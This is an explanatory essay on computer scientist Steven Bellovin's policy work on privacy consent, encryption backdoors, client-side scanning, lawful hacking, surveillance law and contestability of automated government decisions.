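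Some of his objections were first raised when the idea was new. *Protecting Privacy Differently* (Bellovin, 2018) quotes an early critic of government consent forms, who doubted that the average citizen would pay them much attention. A form that spelled out all the consequences would be too complex to understand. The government could also require consent from anyone applying for a federal job, contract or subsidy.

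Bellovin argued that the web had made things worse. Privacy policies are vague and nobody reads them, but even a conscientious reader wouldn't know which ones to read. When someone opens a news article, the browser fetches an advertisement from another company's server. That server can redirect the browser to a third company, which can redirect it again, and each company can record the visit. The reader has agreed, at most, to the newspaper's policy. Bellovin also pointed to data brokers, which buy and sell information about people who have never dealt with them and so have never consented.

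Bellovin admitted that it was unclear what should replace notice and consent. He thought the most promising option was use controls, which let people decide what companies may do with their data instead of who may collect it. Someone might allow a shop to use her address for deliveries but not for advertising. For this to work, her choice would have to stay attached to the address whenever it was copied or sold, and somebody would have to be able to check that each holder obeyed it. Bellovin acknowledged that use controls also had problems and offered them as a stopgap while researchers looked for something better. Until companies could deploy them, he wanted new rules for content embedded in web pages and clearer authority for the FTC to act against privacy violators.

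Few specialists now defend the system he attacked. Lemley, in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World*, writes that privacy scholars are abandoning it "in droves" because the evidence shows that it does very little to protect privacy. The main disagreement is about what should replace it, and Bellovin's own argument also counts against use controls. If people can't understand what they are agreeing to when a company collects their data, they are unlikely to do better when choosing among its possible uses. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law* makes this objection to bills in Congress that would record consumers' preferences, arguing that the issues are too complex and that companies can too easily manipulate the conditions in which people choose. Most such proposals also don't clearly cover what a company infers from a person's behaviour, which may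 be the most valuable part. This seems to be the strongest objection to use controls, and it applies even if they are temporary.

Chris Hoofnagle, a privacy scholar at Berkeley, raised a different problem in 2014. According to O'Reilly's *In the age of connected devices*, he thought that if the law stopped limiting data collection and let businesses decide which uses were harmful, they would collect everything and use it however they liked. This objection applies less to Bellovin's version, because users would decide instead of businesses. But his version would still allow large collections of data to build up, and a rule about permitted uses wouldn't prevent their theft.

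Governments could avoid both problems by setting the rules themselves. The United States already does this for genetic data, which health insurers and employers may not use in their decisions, even with consent. Lawmakers must then decide which uses are harmful, and they can get that wrong too. Chilson (2018), in *When Considering Federal Privacy Legislation*, warned that overly strict limits on data use also hurt people, and preferred case-by-case enforcement.

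Bellovin agreed that harm was a weak point. He noted that American law defines privacy harms poorly and that people who object to data collection often can't explain what is wrong with it beyond a "creepiness factor". His latest CV lists a paper with Shreya Kochar, *Quantifying Creepiness*, due in 2027, on using "predictive privacy" to measure privacy harms. In 2024 he traced the phrase "data shadow", meaning the trail of information that follows a person, to Kerstin Anér, a Swedish member of parliament who coined it in the early 1970s.

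Susser argues in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* that notices may be worth keeping even if consent is not. The FTC's work and Zimmeck's study both support him, because a regulator needs a stated promise to show that a company broke it, and software needs a written policy to compare with an app. The clearer FTC authority that Bellovin requested would make the agency less dependent on what companies choose to promise.

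### Committees and advice

Bellovin advised other parts of the government for much longer than he worked at the FTC. He sat on the Department of Homeland Security's Science and Technology Advisory Committee from 2005 to 2014, and he criticised the department's plans during that time. In 2004 the government had begun EINSTEIN, a classified program to detect intrusions into civilian agencies' computers. Its third version was meant to block intrusions as well, and officials then discussed extending it to privately owned critical infrastructure, such as power companies. In *Can It Really Work?* (2012), Bellovin and four co-authors argued that this would raise serious technical and managerial problems, because private networks differed from the government's in scale and purpose and operated under a complicated mix of laws.

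From 2009 to 2012 he was on the committee that helps the Election Assistance Commission write its technical guidelines for voting systems. In 2006 he and three others had already published a proposal to draw a voting machine's screens in advance, so that the machine would need less software that voters have to trust. That year he also contributed to a study of statewide voter registration databases for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. Shortly before the 2020 election he wrote an article defending mail-in ballots as secure, confidential and trustworthy.

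In 2018 Bellovin and four co-authors proposed rewarding organisations that report cybersecurity "near misses", attacks or errors that almost caused serious damage. They borrowed the idea of near-miss reporting from aviation, which has long collected such reports so that airlines can learn from accidents that almost happened. Bellovin and Adam Shostack, one of those co-authors, wrote an article whose title began "Finally!" to welcome the federal government's 2021 decision to set up a board to review major cyber incidents.

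He also served for a decade on the Computer Science and Telecommunications Board of the National Academies, which advise the government on science. He sat on several of the Academies' study committees, whose subjects ranged from air traffic control to the security of biological research. These committees publish joint reports, so it is hard to credit any one finding to him.

### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

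The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is an independent federal agency that examines how counter-terrorism programs affect privacy and civil liberties. It became much more prominent in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about two of these programs. Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the NSA was collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the NSA was collecting the contents of foreigners' communications with the help of American companies, and incidentally collecting some Americans' messages.

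In July 2013, Bellovin sent the board a submission on the technical issues both programs raised. He was still the FTC's chief technologist then, but he probably wrote as an individual expert, because his CV lists the submission among his own papers and the FTC has no authority over intelligence agencies.

In February 2016 he became the board's first technology scholar, a post he held that year. The board had published its reports on both programs in 2014, so his chance to influence them was his 2013 submission, which he made as one of many outside experts.

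## What has he argued about encryption, surveillance, courts and AI?

Since the 1990s, Bellovin has been involved in a dispute over how governments may access people's communications, and his 2013 submission to the privacy board was a small part of it. He has nearly always made his case with co-authors, most often Matt Blaze, a cryptographer who also worked at AT&T, and Susan Landau, who studies surveillance and cybersecurity policy. In 2023, Usenix gave the three of them its Lifetime Achievement Award, Bellovin's second, for their influence on computer security, law and public policy.

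### Exceptional access

Exceptional access is a built-in means for governments to read encrypted data. The Clipper chip, which the American government proposed in 1993, would have encrypted telephone calls but left a key to each device in escrow for investigators with legal authority. Blaze showed in 1994 that users could defeat the escrow and keep the encryption. Officials then turned to broader schemes, including some in which private companies would hold the keys.

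Bellovin, Blaze and nine others examined what these schemes had in common in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997). They started from the governments' own requirements, which were access to both messages and stored files, anywhere in the world, without the user's knowledge and within two hours at any time of day. Any system that meets these requirements needs an extremely sensitive key, or collection of keys, that is always available. These properties conflict, because the safest place for such a key is a vault that people hardly ever open. Bellovin and his co-authors argued that the problem remains even if several agents each hold part of the key.

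They also rejected the claim that businesses needed the same thing. A company may well want a spare key to its stored files, but it doesn't need one for a phone call, because the two ends can agree on a new key. A spare copy of a signature key is harmful because whoever holds it can forge the owner's signature. In the preface to the 1998 edition, the group wrote that its main finding was still "substantively unchallenged". The government gave up on key escrow in 2000.

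The dispute resumed in 2014, when Apple and other companies were encrypting more data with keys that only their users held. James Comey, then director of the FBI, complained that even when a court authorised a search, investigators could be unable to read what they found. He said he wanted companies to design their products with a "front door" governed by clear legal rules. After the Charlie Hebdo murders in Paris, David Cameron, the British prime minister, said the country should not allow a means of communication that the state could not read even with a warrant signed by the home secretary.

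Bellovin, Blaze, Landau and twelve others replied in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015). They did not object to lawful warrants but doubted that anyone could build the access safely. They considered the most obvious way to add it to a messaging app. Normally, the sender's phone encrypts each message with a random key, encrypts that key with the recipient's public key, and sends both. To give the government access, the phone would also encrypt the random key with another public key, and an escrow agent would hold the matching private key.

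Key escrow would undo two improvements in security. Many systems now provide forward secrecy by agreeing on a new key for each session and destroying it afterwards, so someone who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. Anyone who stole an escrow key could read every message that had ever used it. Many systems also use the same key to encrypt a message and to prove that nobody has altered it, so anyone who obtained the key to read messages could forge them too.

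Key escrow also requires someone to hold the keys. Bellovin and his coauthors asked whether French and German companies would use a product that the American government could read, and whether a message between the United States and China would need both governments' approval. They thought jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle.

The best evidence in "Keys Under Doormats" came from telephone networks, where governments had already required access. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown eavesdroppers tapped about 100 senior Greek officials, including the prime minister, through the lawful-access interface in a Vodafone switch. The National Security Agency later tested switches built to comply with American wiretapping rules and found security problems in every one submitted. "Keys Under Doormats" also cites the FBI's 1992 warning that at most 40% of its wiretaps would be intelligible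 within three years. That prediction was wrong, which is a good reason to distrust official forecasts, but it doesn't help a detective who can't unlock a phone. In 2016 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gave Bellovin and his coauthors its Pioneer Award.

The best reply is that these arguments are not a proof. Daniel Weitzner, one of the fifteen, accepts this. In *Scope and Mission of CS&Law*, Feigenbaum and Weitzner (2025) write that experts have argued that safe access would be extremely difficult at best, but that nobody has proved it impossible. The argument from forward secrecy is also much weaker for data stored on a phone, which has to stay readable for its owner, than for messages in transit, where it is strong.

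Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, proposed a system called CLEAR to address that gap. According to *Wired*, as quoted by Shostack (2018) in *Risky Business*, the goal was to give police access "without significantly increasing security risks" for everyone else. Each phone would hold its own passcode, encrypted with the manufacturer's public key. Police with a warrant would make the phone display the encrypted passcode as a square barcode and send it to the manufacturer, which would decrypt it and return the passcode. The phone would then permanently disable itself so nobody could alter the evidence or use the mechanism in secret.

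Eran Tromer, a cryptographer, found a way for a criminal to open someone else's phone:

1. The criminal gets hold of the victim's phone, activates the police mechanism and copies the barcode.
2. He modifies another phone of the same model so that it displays the victim's barcode.
3. He arranges for the police to seize the modified phone and want to unlock it.
4. The police obtain the passcode and enter it, and the modified phone transmits it to the criminal.

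The attack breaks no encryption. Tromer (2018) wrote in *Eran Tromer's Attack on Ray Ozzie's CLEAR Protocol* that the design requires officers "to trust phones handed to them by criminals". Ozzie had already presented the design to a small group that included Bellovin and several other security experts, and none of them had noticed the flaw.

The National Academies had recently published a list of questions for judging such proposals. Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2018) applied it to Ozzie's design in *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies' Framework*. The five authors, including Landau, also pointed out in Ars Technica's *Op-ed* (2018) that CLEAR dealt only with unlocking phones, one small piece of exceptional access. The break in CLEAR supports the demand in the 2015 paper that governments propose something specific enough for outsiders to attack. It doesn't show that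 every design will break, and Ozzie or someone else might repair this one.

### Scanning on the device

By 2021 some governments and companies preferred client-side scanning, which checks content on the user's device before encryption or after decryption. That August, Apple announced a system to look for known images of child sexual abuse. A child-protection organisation would supply a list of "perceptual hashes", short fingerprints that stay much the same when someone resizes or re-encodes a picture. Apple would install the list on its phones, which would compare it with photos being uploaded to the company's cloud storage. Enough matches would lead to a human review and possibly a report to the authorities.

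One argument for scanning over escrow is that nobody needs a spare key. Scanning also addresses a real loss, because a company can't search messages on its servers once it can no longer read them. Facebook reported more than 20 million cases of suspected abuse material in the United States in 2020. Apple proposed to search only for images already certified as illegal, and users could avoid the search by not backing up their photos to its cloud.

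Bellovin and thirteen co-authors opposed scanning on users' devices in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021; journal version 2024). They argued that scanning everyone's device without a warrant or any suspicion is bulk interception, whatever happens to the message afterwards. Apple's limits were matters of policy, so the same software could look for political material if a government added the right fingerprints to the list, and users would have no way to check. Scanning for other kinds of content would also produce more mistakes. Europol searches seized text for about 5,000 words related to drugs and guns, and the authors expected that a similar list on every phone would flag hunters, gun collectors and novelists.

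They also thought that criminals would evade the scans. At least part of the scanning software has to run on the phone, where an attacker can study it and learn how to alter an image so that it no longer matches. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, disagreed in 2022 and saw no reason why scanning couldn't be done safely in many situations. Better engineering might reduce errors and evasion, but it is harder to see how it could stop a government from changing the list. That risk seems to be the authors' strongest point. Apple abandoned its plan in December 2022.

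The policy dispute was still unsettled at the start of 2026. Feigenbaum and Weitzner note that encryption under users' sole control is legal in the United States and many other countries. A 2018 Australian law can compel companies to help decrypt data unless doing so would create a "systemic" weakness, a term whose meaning is disputed. Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users in February 2025 after the government secretly demanded access. In November 2025 the EU's member governments agreed on a negotiating position that left out compulsory scanning.

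### Lawful hacking

In a 2014 article, Bellovin, Blaze, Landau and Sandy Clark offered the police an alternative called lawful hacking. Investigators with a court order would break into a suspect's device through an existing flaw, which would let them read messages before the device encrypts them. Bellovin later stressed in a post listed on CircleID's *Steven Bellovin* page that the police should use existing holes rather than create new ones.

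The argument relies on the fact that all complex software has flaws. A law that requires access adds a weakness to every user's device, including the devices of people who aren't suspects, whereas an existing flaw endangers users whether or not the police exploit it. Each target also takes effort to hack, which discourages the police from hacking everyone.

But police who depend on flaws have a reason to keep them secret, and every flaw they keep secret leaves other people exposed. Bellovin and his three co-authors recognised this and recommended that the police report flaws to the software's maker. They expected investigators to have time to use a flaw anyway, because makers take a while to release a correction and users take longer to install it. In May 2017, for example, a ransomware worm hit Britain's National Health Service through a flaw that Microsoft had corrected two months earlier.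 Bellovin wrote at the time that many organisations had not installed the correction because patching complex systems is hard and risky. The worm also illustrates the danger of keeping flaws secret, since it used an attack tool that the NSA had developed and then lost control of.

A duty to report is also easy to avoid. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company to open an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. It then said it couldn't submit the flaw for a government review of whether to tell Apple, because it had not bought the technical details. Lawful hacking is probably safer than exceptional access, but only if the disclosure rule also covers tools the police buy.

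### Metadata and source code

American surveillance law depends heavily on the difference between the content of a communication and the information used to deliver it, often called metadata. The Supreme Court ruled in *Katz v. United States* (1967) that the Constitution protects what a person says on the telephone. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) it ruled that the numbers a person dials have no such protection, because the caller knowingly gives them to the telephone company. In "It's Too Complicated", a 2016 law review article, Bellovin, Blaze, Landau and Stephanie Pell argued that content and metadata can't be reliably distinguished on the internet.

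For example, suppose Alice emails her doctor from home. Her computer puts the message into packets addressed to her mail company, and her internet provider needs only that address to deliver them. The doctor's address is inside the packets with the text, so it is content to the internet provider. It becomes metadata when the packets reach the mail company, which reads it to send the message on. If Alice uses an encrypted tunnel to her employer, even the mail company's address is hidden inside another packet and becomes content to her internet provider.

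A court could reply that it only has to ask what information each company needs to do its job. The doctor's address would then be metadata when the mail company holds it and content when the internet provider does. This test works for Alice's email but is harder to apply to web addresses, because the address of a search results page often contains the user's search terms. A judge would also have to know where on the network the police collected each item and which protocol was in use. The reasoning in *Smith* also depends on people knowing what they are handing over, and few internet users do.

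In "Seeking the Source" (2020), Bellovin, Blaze, Landau and Brian Owsley, a law professor and former magistrate judge, argued that criminal defendants have a constitutional right to examine the source code, the human-readable text of a program, when software produces evidence against them. A breath-testing machine, for instance, may give correct readings in every laboratory test and still contain an error that appears only under unusual conditions. Makers reply that their code is a trade secret and that tests are enough to show that a machine is reliable. But tests show only how often a machine is wrong under the conditions tested, and a defendant can't learn from them whether his own case fell outside those conditions. A judge can address the concern about secrecy by letting the defence's expert inspect the code under a protective order.

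### Automated decisions and AI

Bellovin came to AI through similar legal questions. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks. Several justices thought long tracking might violate privacy even if each trip was visible to anyone on the street, but Justice Scalia objected that nobody had explained why four weeks was too long. In 2014, Bellovin, the law professor Renée Hutchins, the machine-learning researcher Tony Jebara and Sebastian Zimmeck proposed using machine learning to answer him. Software that learns patterns from examples can infer facts such as a person's age, sex or occupation from a record of their movements. Researchers can measure how much more it infers as the record gets longer, and courts could use the result to decide when tracking becomes a search.

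The problem is that the limit would change whenever the software improved. In 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* that obtaining seven days of a phone's location records was a search, but it did not adopt any such measurement.

In January 2019 Bellovin wrote an article for Ars Technica defending the claim that algorithms can be biased. Critics had mocked the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for saying so, arguing that algorithms are only mathematics. A system that learns from past decisions will tend to repeat any prejudice in them, even if the mathematics is neutral. If a company rarely hired women, software trained on its records may learn to rate women lower. Defenders of such systems can fairly answer that human managers are biased too and that bias in software is easier to measure, but that is a reason to test the software, and it accepts that software can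 be biased.

His most detailed work on AI is about contestability, the ability of a person affected by an automated decision to learn its basis and challenge it. In *New Report* (2024), a summary Bellovin posted, he and his co-authors called President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI "largely aspirational." In January 2024 Bellovin, Landau, James Dempsey and Ece Kamar held a two-day workshop with officials, companies and advocates to work out what agencies should do. That March, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues made 17 recommendations in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (2024). A full report, *Challenging the Machine* (2024), followed in June, with Robert Pool as a fifth author.

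The recommendations start from the different ways a decision can go wrong. The system may have learned from bad data, or its programmers may have misunderstood the law. It may have the wrong facts about one person, or an official may misread what it recommends. Some systems also make a certain percentage of errors even when everyone does everything right. An explanation of how the software works won't necessarily uncover all of these, so the authors wanted agencies to plan for challenges from the moment they consider automation. Their main proposals were:

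- Agencies should tell the public before they adopt a system, and tell individuals when it played a part in their case, in enough detail for them to contest the result.
- If a system can harm people, its designers must choose a technique that those people or their representatives can understand. Some kinds of AI may be unsuitable.
- The same inputs must give the same output at the time of a challenge, so agencies have to keep records of each version.
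- The software must not replace the legal test. If the law promises treatment that is a "medical necessity", a patient must be able to present evidence of necessity that the software never considered.
- Contractors must not use trade secrecy to block a challenge, and agencies must be able to abandon a system that turns out not to be contestable enough.

Notice has a different purpose here than in the privacy policies Bellovin criticised. The decision has already been made and the recipient knows how it affects her, so she doesn't have to predict what a company might do with her data.

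The most serious practical objection is that many people still won't be able to use these rights. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), a study of public defenders, cites interviews with civil servants in Amsterdam, who found contestability hard to implement partly because citizens struggle to understand the figures used to judge a model's performance. Landau and colleagues knew that poor people already have trouble appealing against benefit cuts, often without a lawyer, and they called for simpler procedures and for testing with the people affected. They did not say who would pay for more lawyers. Using a model that people can understand may also lead to more mistakes than using one that nobody can explain, though a low overall error rate is little help to someone whose own benefits were wrongly stopped.

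Bellovin and his co-authors wanted binding federal standards that built on Biden's order, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. White House guidance that April still told agencies to offer human review and appeals in high-impact cases, but only "when appropriate", which is much weaker than what the co-authors had asked for.

Bellovin has written little about AI since then. In 2025 he published papers on privacy regulation and on the limits of online age checks, and his May 2026 book, *Don't Get Hacked!*, is about security at home. In *Why Legislators Need Technologists* (2025), a blog post about a Michigan bill to restrict pornography and the tools for getting around filters, he wrote that automated content moderation doesn't work and that human moderation doesn't scale. He has said little in public about whether advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe,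 and his work on contestability doesn't indicate his view.
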